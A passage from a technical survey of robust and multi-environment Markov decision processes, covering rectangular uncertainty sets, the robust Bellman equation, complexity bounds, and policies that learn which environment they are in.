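| Linked real parameters | ∀ℝ-complete (Junges and colleagues) | ∀ℝ-complete (*Adaptive Policy Portfolios*) | hard for ∀ℝ and Σ₂ᵖ*, in ∃∀ℝ | ∃∀ℝ-complete* |

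## Letting nature choose separately at every state

The hardness results above rely on links between states, where what the environment does in one state constrains what it does in another. The oldest response is to ignore these links and let nature, an imaginary opponent who chooses the environment, pick the transition probabilities independently at each state. This adds environments to the set, so the worst case can only stay the same or get worse. But the larger set has a regular structure that allows dynamic programming, the state-by-state calculation behind value iteration and policy iteration, to work again.

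Satia and Lave studied MDPs with uncertain probabilities as early as 1973. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently developed the modern theory. Because the best policy for an estimated MDP can be very sensitive to errors in the estimates, they considered a set of plausible distributions around each estimate and looked for the policy with the best worst-case performance.

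### Two kinds of independence

Let U(s, a) be a set of possible distributions over the next state when the policy plays action a in state s. A set of environments is (s,a)-rectangular if it is the product of such sets. That is, choosing any one distribution from U(s, a) for each state-action pair always gives an environment in the set.

A set is s-rectangular if it is a product over states only. Each element of the local set U(s) fixes the distributions of all actions in s together, so the set may link actions within a state but not across states. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to this larger class in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013).

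In the examples from Suilen and colleagues, the set in which every probability varies independently is (s,a)-rectangular, and the set that links actions a and b in the same state is only s-rectangular. If a probability in another state must also equal the one under a, the set is neither.

Limiting the uncertainty jointly across the actions in a state can make the worst case much milder. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies sets in which the total deviation from the estimates across all actions in a state must stay within a budget. Nature can use the budget to make one action much worse or several actions slightly worse, but it can't make every action much worse at once.

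### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the policy plays a in state s, with some steps still to come. Nature picks a distribution p from U(s, a) now, and its later choices determine the expected reward W(s′) that the policy collects from each possible next state s′. The total is

R(s, a) + Σ p(s′) · W(s′).

The weights p(s′) are never negative, so whatever p is, the total is smallest when every W(s′) is as small as possible. Under rectangularity, nature can achieve this for all next states at once, because its choice in one state does not restrict its choices in the others. We can therefore minimize each W(s′) separately and then minimize over p alone. This step can fail in a coupled set, because the environment that minimizes W at one next state may not minimize it at another.

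The policy can also choose its best action in each next state separately. With discounting, the best robust values therefore satisfy

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) ].

This is Bellman's equation with a minimization inside it. The original question is whether there exists a policy that is good enough for all environments. The robust Bellman equation splits this into single steps, so that at each state there must exist an action whose average next-state value is good enough for all local distributions. The table V summarizes everything that happens later, so an algorithm never has to consider two states' uncertainty together.

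The right-hand side defines the robust Bellman operator, which turns one table of values into another. If two tables differ by at most δ in every state, then each weighted average differs by at most δ, and so do the minimum and the maximum. After discounting, the new tables differ by at most γδ. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore converges to a unique solution from any starting table. With γ = 0.9, the error falls by a factor of ten every 22 rounds.

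The speed of each round depends on the inner minimization. For intervals, Suilen and colleagues describe a method that sorts the next states by value and gives the worst ones as much probability as possible. In the drug example, suppose the mild drug cures with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, changes nothing with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and fails with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The lower limits add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. Failure is the worst outcome, so the method adds 0.2 to it, raising it to its upper limit of 0.4. The remaining 0.1 goes to "no change", raising it to 0.5, and the cure stays at 0.1. The equation becomes v = max(0.5, 0.1 + 0.5v), whose solution is 0.5, so the strong drug is the robust choice.

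Iyengar treats sets that contain every distribution p within a relative entropy t of an estimate q. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The minimization then has as many unknowns as there are next states, but its result equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λt − λ · log Σ q(s′) · exp(−V(s′)/λ) ],

which has a single unknown.

In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states, robust value iteration took about as many iterations as ordinary value iteration, roughly 150, and a little less than twice the time. With 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, had found that the robust recursion has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion, and concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost".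 For s-rectangular sets the inner problem is harder, because it involves all of a state's actions together. Ho and colleagues reduce it to a few simple projection problems, and their algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than those for ordinary MDPs.

### Which policies are enough

With (s,a)-rectangularity, nature's best reply gives each action one number, so some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal, as for a single known MDP.

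With s-rectangularity, randomizing can help if nature chooses for the state before seeing which action the policy has drawn. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, nature chooses a probability x between 0.1 and 0.9. Action a gives a reward of 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, while action b gives 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise. If nature sees the action first, it sets x to 0.9 against a and 0.1 against b, so the policy's expected reward is 55 either way. If nature must choose x first, a policy that flips a fair coin between the actions has an expected reward of 75 whatever x is. If the local sets are also convex, meaning they contain every weighted average of their members, some memoryless randomized policy is optimal.

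In both cases the order of the quantifiers no longer matters. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, let V be the table of best robust values. Each state and action has a distribution that is worst against V, and by rectangularity these distributions together form a single environment in the set. V satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation in this environment, so no policy can do better than V there. Therefore, if no policy reaches the threshold in all environments, no policy reaches it in this one, and the ∀∃ sentence is false whenever the ∃∀ sentence is. For convex s-rectangular sets, von Neumann's minimax theorem provides such an environment. In the example with 50 and 100, it is x = 0.5, where both actions yield 75 on average.

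The argument also covers policies with memory, because remembering the past does not help in a known environment. It also shows that, for the worst case, it does not matter whether nature's choice is fixed (the static formulation) or may change (the dynamic one). Iyengar proves that a memoryless policy has the same worst-case value in both. He adds that memoryless policies are not optimal in the static formulation, but that a policy that learns would be. This is wrong for the worst case, because the worst environment above is fixed and limits every policy to V, so learning can help only in milder environments.

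Convexity matters for this conclusion in the s-rectangular case. If nature can choose only between two extremes, the policy may be able to recognize the choice from past outcomes. Optimal policies for nonconvex s-rectangular sets can therefore need both memory and randomization.

### Polytopes given by inequalities

People usually describe local uncertainty with linear inequalities, such as upper and lower limits on probabilities. The distributions that satisfy them form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Suilen and Pérez determine how hard the robust problem is in this case.

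To evaluate a deterministic policy π under (s,a)-rectangularity, maximize the sum of the variables v(s) subject to

v(s) ≤ R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ p(s′) · v(s′) for every state s and every p in U(s, π(s)).

There are infinitely many constraints, one for each p. But for fixed v, finding the worst p is itself a minimizing linear program, and its dual is a maximizing program in other variables w with the same optimum. The constraints therefore require a quantity to be at most the dual's maximum, which holds if some feasible w gives a dual value at least that large. This replaces "for all p" with "there is a w", so the solver can search for w and v together. The result is an ordinary linear program of polynomial size, so policy evaluation is in P.

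The same trick doesn't find the best policy, because v(s) would then have to be at least a minimum for every action, and such constraints do not describe a convex region, as Iyengar observed. Ho and colleagues report that Grand-Clément and Petrik found a convex formulation in 2024, but its coefficients are exponentially large. The trick does show that the threshold problem is in NP, because a deterministic policy is a short certificate that a linear program can check. The problem is also in coNP, by the argument about quantifiers. If the answer is no, there is an environment at the corners of the polytopes in which no policy meets the threshold, and solving that one ordinary MDP confirms it.

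Robust policy iteration finds an optimal policy by repeatedly evaluating the current policy with the linear program above, then solving one small linear program for each state and action to find actions that would improve the policy. Suilen and Pérez bound the number of rounds for N states and M actions by T · N(M − 1), where T is about N/(1 − γ) · log(N²/(1 − γ)). For a hundred states, ten actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about ten million rounds, but the algorithm took at most eight in their experiments.

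The bound is polynomial if γ is fixed. If γ is part of the input, 1/(1 − γ) can be exponential in the number of digits of γ, and nobody knows whether even ordinary policy iteration avoids this exponential dependence. Suilen and Pérez also note that, for fixed γ, the method would be strongly polynomial if linear programming were. OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in November 2026.

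The experiments computed a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states of an MDP behave. Suilen and Pérez prove that this metric equals the robust value of an (s,a)-rectangular problem whose states are pairs of the original states. With 10,000 pairs, robust policy iteration took about six and a half minutes and robust value iteration took 88 minutes. With 160,000 pairs, policy iteration ran out of memory and value iteration exceeded its two-hour limit. The large linear program in policy iteration saves time but needs more memory.

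A reduction from parity games to the robust problem gives a lower bound. In a parity game, two players move a token forever through a finite graph whose states are numbered, and the winner depends on whether the largest number the token visits infinitely often is even or odd. A known reduction turns this into a game with discounted rewards, in which one player picks an action and the other picks the next state. This game becomes a robust MDP when U(s, a) contains all distributions over the permitted next states. Nature can always achieve the worst case at a corner of this set, which means moving to one particular state with certainty, so it plays the role of the second player.

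When Suilen and Pérez wrote, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, so one for robust MDPs would have settled an old question. The polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, listed in Kalai's 2026 post, has since settled it. The same algorithm solves (s,a)-rectangular problems whose input lists the corners of every polytope, because nature then has a short list of moves. It does not directly cover polytopes given by inequalities, which can have too many corners to list. For example, if each of 20 next states may receive a probability of at most 1/10, the polytope has 184,756 corners.

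For s-rectangular sets, the policy's probabilities x(s, a) become unknowns too. A threshold κ is reachable exactly if there are values v and probabilities x, with v at least κ in the initial state, such that for every state s and all distributions u in U(s)

v(s) ≤ Σ x(s, a) · [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ u(a, s′) · v(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over the actions. This is an ∃∀ sentence over the real numbers, and Suilen and Pérez conclude that the problem is in PSPACE. Duality gives a slightly better bound. For fixed v and x, the worst u is again the solution of a linear program, so "for all u" can become "there is a w" here as well. The unknowns x and v still multiply each other, so the result is a system of polynomial inequalities and not a linear program. But only existential quantifiers remain, and the problem is in ∃ℝ.

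These results are for discounted rewards. They also hold for the probability of reaching a target if memoryless policies suffice and all environments allow the same transitions, meaning that a move possible in one environment is possible in all of them. It is not known whether the problem gets harder without that condition.

### What independence costs

In the two-action example, (s,a)-rectangularity lets nature combine the 0.2 that a achieves in e2 with the 0.3 that b achieves in e1, although no environment on the list has both. The robust value is then 0.3, even though a policy can achieve 0.55. Under s-rectangularity, nature must choose e1, e2 or a mixture for both actions together, which gives the correct value of 0.55.

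The second answer is exact only because the example has a single state with any uncertainty. The chain of numbers Raskin and Sankur used for their hardness proof has several such states. If nature can choose the risky action separately in each state, the best policy flips a fair coin every time.

| What nature may choose separately | Two-action example | Chain for 2, 3, 6 | Chain of ten numbers near 1,000 |
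|---|---|---|---|
| Each action in each state | 0.3 | 1/36 | about 10^−30 |
| Each state | 0.55 | 7/24 | about 0.001 |
| Nothing: one environment throughout | 0.55 | 37/72 | about 0.5 |

In the bottom row, the policy has one bit of memory. As the chain gets longer, the rectangular guarantees shrink towards zero, while the true value stays above one half.

Iyengar gives an example without any decisions, based on a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and then reveals its colour. If blue balls make up a share q of the urn, the ball is not green with probability 1/3 + q, and a ball that is not green is red with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + q). The product is 1/3 for every q. Rectangularity allows nature to use a different q in each step. With q = 0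 in the first step and q = 2/3 in the second, the probability of red drops to 1/9, even though a third of the balls are red.

Raskin and Sankur object that the independence assumption is a simplification that gives only pessimistic guarantees, and that it makes no use of what the history reveals about the environment. If the choice between a and b recurs many times in the same unknown environment, a policy can try both, work out whether it is in e1 or e2, and from then on succeed at least 80% of the time. If nature can choose again each time, no policy can guarantee more than 55%. Both problems arise because the assumption enlarges the set of environments. Learning has no worst-case value within a convex rectangular set, but that set contains environments the modeller never believed in.

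Letting nature choose separately at every state still gives a valid guarantee, because every environment on the original list also belongs to its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains the list. A policy's value in the extension is therefore a lower bound on its true robust value. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that for any set, the (s,a)-rectangular bound is at most the s-rectangular bound, which is at most the policy's value in every actual environment. Both bounds are easy to compute if the local sets are convex and simple. If the bound reaches ν, the problem is solved. If it falls short, the result is inconclusive, and a more computationally demanding method has to decide. For a list of environments, evaluating the resulting policy in each one is also worthwhile, since its true value may be higher than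 the bound.

Independence is sometimes the right model. Iyengar compares routing in two kinds of network. A driver who returns to a junction does so after enough time for the traffic to have changed, so nature may plausibly choose again. A data packet returns so quickly that the delays are probably still the same. He also tested robust policies in small simulations of deciding when to stop a process. With sets large enough to contain the true model with 95% confidence, the robust policy did about 15% worse than the ordinary policy when the estimates were correct, but its worst case was more than 2.5 times as good. That worst case is also rectangular, so the figures don't measure how much of the caution was unnecessary.

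### Partial relaxations

Several models are designed to keep some links between states while still allowing dynamic programming. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, propose a factor model, now usually called r-rectangular. Every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of r basic distributions, and nature chooses each basic distribution independently. For example, the outcome on every road in a network could be a mixture of a "dry" and an "icy" distribution, with known weights for each road. If nature makes the icy distribution worse, it does so for every road at once.

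Such a set links all states, yet an optimal policy is deterministic, memoryless and easy to compute if rewards do not depend on the next state. Each basic distribution w enters every state's calculation through the same number, Σ w(s′) · V(s′), with a nonnegative weight. The w that minimizes this number is therefore the worst choice for all states at once, so nature would gain nothing from choosing separately in each state.

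Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the r-rectangular value equals the value of the rectangular extension, and that the same is true of a variant in which the weights can also vary. The links between states therefore do not improve the guarantee. These models can still give better guarantees than a cruder rectangular set, because the factors may imply tighter limits on each local distribution.

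Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove that this is unavoidable. Dynamic programming computes the correct worst case for every policy, reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if, for every way of assigning numerical values to the transitions out of each state, the set contains one environment that is worst in all states simultaneously. Among convex sets, only the rectangular ones have this property. So a link between states that would make the guarantee less pessimistic also prevents nature from choosing the worst transitions in every state at once, which ordinary dynamic programming cannot handle. The theorem does not rule out other algorithms, such as the polynomial-time check for Markov chains with a fixed number of shared parameters.

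Another approach is to add information to the states. Mannor and colleagues (2016) introduced k-rectangular sets, in which nature's earlier choices may restrict its later ones in a limited number of ways. Suppose a process has to survive three steps, each with probability 0.9, and nature can lower this to 0.5 in at most one of them. The true worst case is 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.405, while the rectangular extension gives 0.5³ = 0.125. Recording in each state whether nature has already intervened doubles the number of states, and dynamic programming on them gives 0.405. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that enlarging the state space in this way makes k-rectangular problems with a finite number of steps efficiently solvable. The optimal policies depend on the history, so the better guarantee requires a policy with memory.

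## Letting the policy remember and learn which environment it is in

In a multi-environment MDP, the true environment never changes, so a policy with memory can use what happens as evidence about which environment it is in. For example, if a patient improves on the mild drug, that patient is more likely to belong to the population in which the mild drug works well.

*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives the examples of an attacker guessing a password that does not change and a robot moving around an obstacle whose position is fixed but unknown. Closely related models are called hidden-model, multi-model and concurrent MDPs. Hidden-parameter MDPs differ in having a probability distribution over the environments.

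### One trial round

In the two-action example, action a succeeds with probability 0.9 in e1 and 0.2 in e2, and action b with probability 0.3 in e1 and 0.8 in e2. With a single decision, no policy can guarantee a success probability above 0.55. Now suppose the decision-maker first tries one action, say a, in a round that does not count, and sees whether it succeeds.

| Policy after trying a | Value in e1 | Value in e2 | Robust value |
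|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a after a success, play b after a failure | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Play b whatever happened | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Repeat-or-switch with probability 25/33, otherwise b | 39/55 | 39/55 | 39/55, about 0.71 |

The last policy always plays b after a failure. After a success, it plays a with probability 25/33 and b with probability 8/33.

No policy with one trial does better. Suppose the environment is e1 with probability 2/11 and e2 with probability 9/11. If a succeeds in the trial, the two environments become equally likely, since 2/11 · 0.9 = 9/11 · 0.2, and then a and b are equally good. After a failure of a, or after any trial of b, playing b is best. So always playing b gives the highest average, (2 · 0.3 + 9 · 0.8)/11 = 39/55. A policy that exceeded 39/55 in both environments would also exceed it on average, which is impossible.

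The trial helps deterministic policies even more than randomized ones. It raises the best guarantee of a deterministic policy from 0.3 to 0.68, which is more than a randomized policy could achieve without a trial. A regulator who insists on a deterministic policy therefore gives up much less when there is a trial.

With more trials, the guarantee approaches 0.8, the best attainable value in e2. Raskin and Sankur use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling errors, to show that if an event's probabilities differ by η between two environments, 2 · ln(1/ε)/η² observations are enough to identify the true one with an error of at most ε. The success probabilities of a differ by 0.7, so 19 trials bring the error below 1% and the guarantee above 0.79. If they differed by only 0.01, the formula would require about 92,000 trials. Learning is therefore useful when the environments differ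 clearly or the same decision recurs very often, which may not be the case for a doctor with one patient.

The guarantee never reaches exactly 0.8. Every sequence of trial outcomes is possible in e2, so a policy attains 0.8 there only if it plays b after every sequence, and then its value in e1 is 0.3.

### When finite memory is not enough

The trial round shows that a policy may need randomization as well as memory. A policy may even need unlimited memory, which Bordais and Raskin (2026) illustrate in a slightly simplified form with a card game in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*. A deck has three cards of two types, with two copies of one type. The player repeatedly draws a card and puts it back. After each draw the game stops with probability 1/10, and the player must then guess which type has two copies.

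The best policy is to guess the type drawn more often and flip a coin if there is a tie. It is right with probability about 0.815 in both environments, while a policy that remembers only the last card is right with probability 2/3. To find the more frequent type, the player must track the difference between the two counts, which has no upper limit.

Suppose a policy has only m memory values, and the player draws more than m cards of type 1 in a row, followed by cards of type 2. By the mth type 2 card, the memory has returned to a value it already held since the last type 1 card, and from then on it cycles. The policy therefore makes the same guess at that point, when type 1 is still ahead, as it does after many more type 2 cards, when type 2 is ahead. One of these guesses is wrong, and both histories have positive probability, so the policy falls short of the optimum. Raskin and Sankur prove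 this for an equivalent example. They also prove that finite memory is enough to come within any ε > 0 of what an arbitrary policy achieves. In the card game, the player can stop counting at some large difference.

### The missing card and the duplicate card

A policy wins almost surely if it succeeds with probability 1 in every environment. Winning limit-surely requires only that, for every ε > 0, some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment. The two are equivalent in a single MDP but can differ when there are several environments. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, by Raskin and Sankur with Krishnendu Chatterjee and Laurent Doyen, explains the difference with two games.

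In one game, one card is missing from a standard deck of 52. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired, and must eventually name the missing card. There are 52 environments, one for each card that may be missing. The player can wait until 51 different cards have appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average, and then name the remaining one. This wins with probability 1, because a run in which one of the 51 cards never appears is possible but has probability 0.

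In the other game, somebody has added a duplicate of one card to make a deck of 53, and the player must name the duplicate. The best approach is to draw many times and name the most frequent card. About 2,700 draws are enough to be right with probability 99%, and more draws raise the probability further, but it never reaches 1. Whenever the player guesses, the cards drawn so far could have come from any of the 52 possible decks, and the guess would be wrong for 51 of them. The player can therefore win limit-surely but not almost surely.

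A transition is revealing if it is possible in some environments and impossible in others. In the game with a missing card, for example, seeing the queen of hearts proves that it is not the one missing. In the duplicate game, the environments differ only in the probabilities of the draws, so the player has to learn by sampling.

Repeatedly failing to see an outcome is also evidence. Suppose a harmless test is positive half the time in one population of patients and never in the other. A positive result shows that the patient is from the first population. A patient from that population has less than a one-in-a-million chance of testing negative 20 times in a row, so after 20 negative results the doctor can give the irreversible treatment meant for the other population. Again, more tests can make the chance of error as small as desired, but not zero.

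### Deciding whether almost-sure winning is possible

Suppose a lock opens with key A in one environment and key B in the other, and the right key works with probability 1/2 on each try. Always using the same key fails in one of the environments. Alternating between the keys, or choosing one at random each time, opens the lock with probability 1 in both, because the wrong key does no damage and the right one is tried repeatedly until it works.

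*The Value Problem* turns this into a general rule. Assume that no revealing transition occurs. Let W be a set of states such that, in each environment separately, some policy wins with probability 1 from every state in W without ever leaving W. Then a single policy wins almost surely in all environments. It rotates through the policies for e1, e2 and so on, following each for as many steps as W has states, until it reaches a part of the model where the current policy is certain to win. Each attempt stays in W, so a failed attempt does no lasting harm, and every attempt made for the true environment has some minimum chance of success. So once the dangerous states are removed, the ∀∃ sentence implies the ∃∀ sentence.

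Finding the largest such W takes only ordinary MDP computations. The algorithm starts with the states from which one can win with probability 1 in each environment separately, deletes those from which the process cannot be kept inside the set, and repeats until nothing changes.

Revealing transitions shorten the list of possible environments. If the process makes a transition that is impossible in e3, then e3 is off the list from then on. The algorithm therefore solves the problem for the shorter list first, and treats the transition as a win or a loss depending on the result. With two environments, a revealing transition leaves a single known MDP, and Raskin and Sankur show that the whole computation takes polynomial time. It remains polynomial for any fixed number of environments. But a list of n environments has 2^n sublists, which is more than a million when n is 20.

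Van der Vegt and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete for lists of any length when the objective is to reach a target. The set of environments still possible can only shrink, so it changes at most as many times as there are environments. The part of the problem in which the set stays the same has polynomial size. An algorithm can therefore work through the sets one after another and discard each result after using it, which takes a lot of time but only polynomial memory.

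For the lower bound, they reduce from formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as

∀x ∃y : (x or y) and (not x or not y).

As in the 3-SAT reduction, there is one environment per clause. A coin flip chooses x, the policy chooses y, and the process reaches the target as soon as a literal satisfies the true environment's clause. The policy that always sets y to the opposite of x wins in both environments. Unlike the memoryless policies in that reduction, a policy here can react to earlier coin flips. It must win with probability 1, so it needs a response to every sequence of flips, as the alternating quantifiers require. For memoryless policies, the problem is only NP-complete.

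A winning policy can also be very large. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe a model with 2n environments, grouped in pairs, and a number of states proportional to n. In step i, the process moves to either state aᵢ or state bᵢ. It always moves to aᵢ in one environment of pair i and always to bᵢ in the other. In all other environments, the two states are equally likely. After n steps, exactly one environment of each pair is still possible. The policy then has n guesses to name the true environment, so it must guess exactly the n that remain. To do this, it has to remember which of the 2^n possible combinations it has seen, which takes more than a million memory values for 20 pairs.

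Almost-sure winning depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. *The Value Problem* shows that a finite-memory policy that wins almost surely in one environment also does so in every other environment with the same possible transitions. A short list of environments can therefore represent infinitely many. The guarantee also holds when the estimated probabilities are wrong, as long as no possible transition has been mistaken for an impossible one, or the reverse.

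### Deciding whether limit-sure winning is possible

Removing dangerous states is not enough for limit-sure winning, because a policy may have to take a small risk at the end, as in the duplicate game, where every guess can be wrong. *The Value Problem* nevertheless reduces this question to shorter lists too. It considers parity objectives, which number the states and require the smallest number visited infinitely often to be even. Reaching a target, avoiding a danger and repeatedly returning to a charging station are special cases.

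The algorithm handles revealing transitions as before. It then looks for regions where the process can circulate forever in every environment and where some transition has different probabilities in different environments. Inside such a region, the policy can sample that transition as many times as needed. This splits the list of environments into two shorter lists, and the region is limit-sure winning exactly if it is limit-sure winning for both.

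The remaining cases are like the harmless test. In these cases, a state is limit-sure winning exactly if some policy is certain to reach a point where it can bet on one environment e. The bet must win with probability 1 if e is the true environment, and while betting, the policy must visit only states that are limit-sure winning for the list without e. The policy pursues the bet for a long time. If it has not won by then, it drops e from the list and continues with the rest, with a small risk that e was the true environment.

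Each of these steps shortens the list, so polynomial memory is enough, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. For a fixed number of environments, it can be solved in polynomial time, as Raskin and Sankur had already shown for two. Deterministic policies suffice for both almost-sure and limit-sure winning, though they may need exponential memory.

### A practical algorithm

The memory-saving method recomputes the same results many times, so van der Vegt and colleagues wrote a faster program, PAGE (partial game exploration), on top of the model checker Storm. PAGE turns the problem into a game in which one player sees the current state and the set of environments still possible, and chooses an action. An opponent then picks one of these environments to determine the next transition.

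The opponent may pick a different environment at every step, so the game has the same independence as an (s,a)-rectangular model, except that the opponent cannot pick an environment that the history has excluded. If the player can win the game, the original problem has a solution. The converse holds for models in which no state can recur, but it can fail otherwise. With the lock, the opponent can always pick the environment in which the current key is wrong, so the player loses, although alternating between the keys solves the original problem. When states can recur, losing the game therefore doesn't show that the original problem has no solution.

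PAGE builds only part of the game and evaluates it twice, first counting all unexplored states as lost and then counting them as won. States won in the first evaluation are certainly won, and states lost in the second are certainly lost. PAGE then explores further only where the answer is still unclear. It also uses the fact that a policy that wins for a set of environments wins for every subset.

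The experiments compared PAGE with two methods for partially observable MDPs, with a limit of 30 minutes and 32 gigabytes of memory. One tracks the possible environments in a similar way but was built for more general questions, and PAGE was faster in almost all cases. The other uses a logic solver to search for policies with little memory, and it cannot show that no policy exists. PAGE's speed depended heavily on the order in which it explored states. On one unsolvable problem with 20 environments and 42 states, it took 0.8 seconds with one order and 174 seconds with another, while the general method took 576 seconds. With 24 environments and 50 states, PAGE took 8.3 seconds with the faster order, while the slower order and the general method both ran out of memory.

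### Thresholds below 1

If the threshold is below 1, the problem is NP-hard even for two environments, by the reduction from product partition. Raskin and Sankur show that the best policy with a given number of memory values can be found in polynomial space, because the search can be written as a system of polynomial equations. Gradient methods also search for such policies, but without a guarantee of finding the best one. For policies with unlimited memory, Raskin and Sankur solve only the gap problem, which allows an error of ε.

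Their argument shows that a finite-memory policy can imitate any other policy. The finite-memory policy follows the original for a long, fixed number of steps. By then, with high probability, the process has either ended or passed often enough through transitions that distinguish the environments. In the latter case, the finite-memory policy switches to the best policy for the environment that looks most plausible. This takes a lot of memory, and the algorithm needs double exponential space, which grows like 2^(2^n). *The Value Problem* extended this approach from two environments to any number, with the same space bound.

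Bordais and Raskin improved the bound by using average success probabilities. In the universal version of the problem, considered so far, an adversary picks the environment. In the prior version, the environment is drawn at random from a known distribution, the prior, and the value of a policy is its average success probability. For any prior, the best average is at least as high as the best guarantee. Bordais and Raskin prove that the best guarantee equals the lowest best average over all priors. In the trial-round example, the best average is lowest when e1 has probability 2/11, which is why that prior could be used to prove that 39/55 is optimal. Without the trial, the best average is lowest when the prior gives equal probabilities, and the value is 0.55.

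The prior version is easier to compute because Bayes' rule gives a definite belief after each step. In the card game with three cards, suppose the player initially gives the deck with two type 1 cards a probability of 1/4. Drawing a type 2 card lowers this to 1/7, and drawing a type 1 card raises it to 2/5. After enough informative steps, the belief in at least one environment is very likely to be close to zero. The algorithm can then drop that environment, since this changes the value by no more than the probability dropped. It continues until only one environment is left and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

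The algorithm for the universal version searches a fine grid of priors. With two environments, it can instead repeatedly narrow an interval of priors. The gap problem is therefore in EXPSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with exponential memory. Polynomial memory is enough if writing the probabilities in unary (1/5 with five strokes) does not make the input much longer.

Deciding exactly whether some policy reaches the threshold ν in all environments appears to be an open problem for thresholds below 1. Increasingly fine approximations eventually show whether the best robust value is above or below ν, but they never give an answer if it equals ν. None of these works offers another way to settle that case or proves that there is none. The card game suggests where the difficulty lies, because its best value is an infinite sum over all possible histories, each of which contributes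 according to the environment that makes it more likely.

With a fixed number of steps, the sum is finite and the exact problem is decidable. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* proves that an algorithm can solve it with polynomial memory, even if the decision-maker sees the state only imperfectly. A policy needs to mix at most as many deterministic policies as there are environments, just as the best policy in the trial round mixes two. The algorithm guesses these policies one at a time, action by action, and stores only their values.

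### How partial observation compares

Evidence about a fixed environment accumulates, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) the hidden part of the state can keep changing, so the decision-maker can lose information. Many questions that are decidable for multi-environment MDPs are therefore undecidable for POMDPs, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in all cases. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) shows that the threshold problem is undecidable even for one fixed threshold and POMDPs with a single observation, in which the decision-maker learns nothing. The proof encodes a simple kind of computer, so an algorithm for the threshold problem would also decide whether any given program halts.

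For the objective of reaching a target, the results compare as follows. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

| Question | Fixed number of environments | List of any length | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure winning | P | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Limit-sure winning | P | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Threshold below 1, with a gap of ε | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | undecidable |
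| Exact threshold below 1 | NP-hard, decidability apparently open | NP-hard, decidability apparently open | undecidable |
| Exact threshold within a fixed number of steps | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Researchers disagree on whether multi-environment MDPs are a kind of POMDP. Raskin and Sankur introduced them as a special class of POMDPs, and van der Vegt and colleagues call them a proper subclass. The usual translation makes the environment a hidden part of the state, drawn at random at the start. *The Value Problem*, which Raskin and Sankur co-wrote, rejects this classification because an adversary picks the environment, which a POMDP cannot express. Deterministic policies are also always good enough in a POMDP, whereas a multi-environment MDP can require randomization. In the trial round, for example, the value is 0.68 with deterministic policies and 0.71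 with randomized ones.

The distinction between prior and universal versions largely resolves the disagreement. Bordais and Raskin note that only the prior version is a special kind of POMDP. For almost-sure and limit-sure winning, the distinction does not matter as long as the prior gives every environment a positive probability. A policy that succeeds with probability 1 on average must do so in each environment, so van der Vegt and colleagues lose nothing by their translation. For thresholds below 1, the two versions are different problems. Bordais and Raskin also prove a partial converse, that any POMDP in which uncertainty about the state, measured by entropy, never grows on average can be rewritten as a multi-environment MDP with a prior, although the result may be exponentially larger. Individual observations can still increase the uncertainty, as when the player's belief moves from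 1/4 to 2/5.

Both kinds of uncertainty can occur together, for example when a robot has noisy sensors and its designers are unsure how noisy they are. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) compare the complexity of solving a list of POMDPs with that of solving a single one, when the number of steps is fixed. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, so the list is no harder in this sense. For MDPs, going from one model to a list raises the complexity from polynomial time to PSPACE-complete.

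Their explanation is that drawing a POMDP at random from a list, without revealing which one, gives another POMDP, while drawing an MDP in the same way gives a model that is not an MDP. The same closure holds for POMDPs in which the decision-maker observes nothing and for those with deterministic transitions and observations. For both classes, the problem is NP-complete whether there is one environment or several. Closure fails for POMDPs whose sensor either reveals the true state or shows nothing. For these, the problem is NP-complete with one known model but PSPACE-complete when the environments differ in how often the sensor works.

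Bovy and colleagues also consider randomized policies that depend only on the latest observation and the time. Finding the best one is NP-complete for a POMDP. For a list of POMDPs, even if they are all MDPs, it is ∃ℝ-complete, as it is for memoryless randomized policies. Giving up memory moves the problem only from PSPACE-complete to ∃ℝ-complete, and the policy can no longer learn which environment it is in.

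## Exact search: integer programs, counterexamples and abstraction

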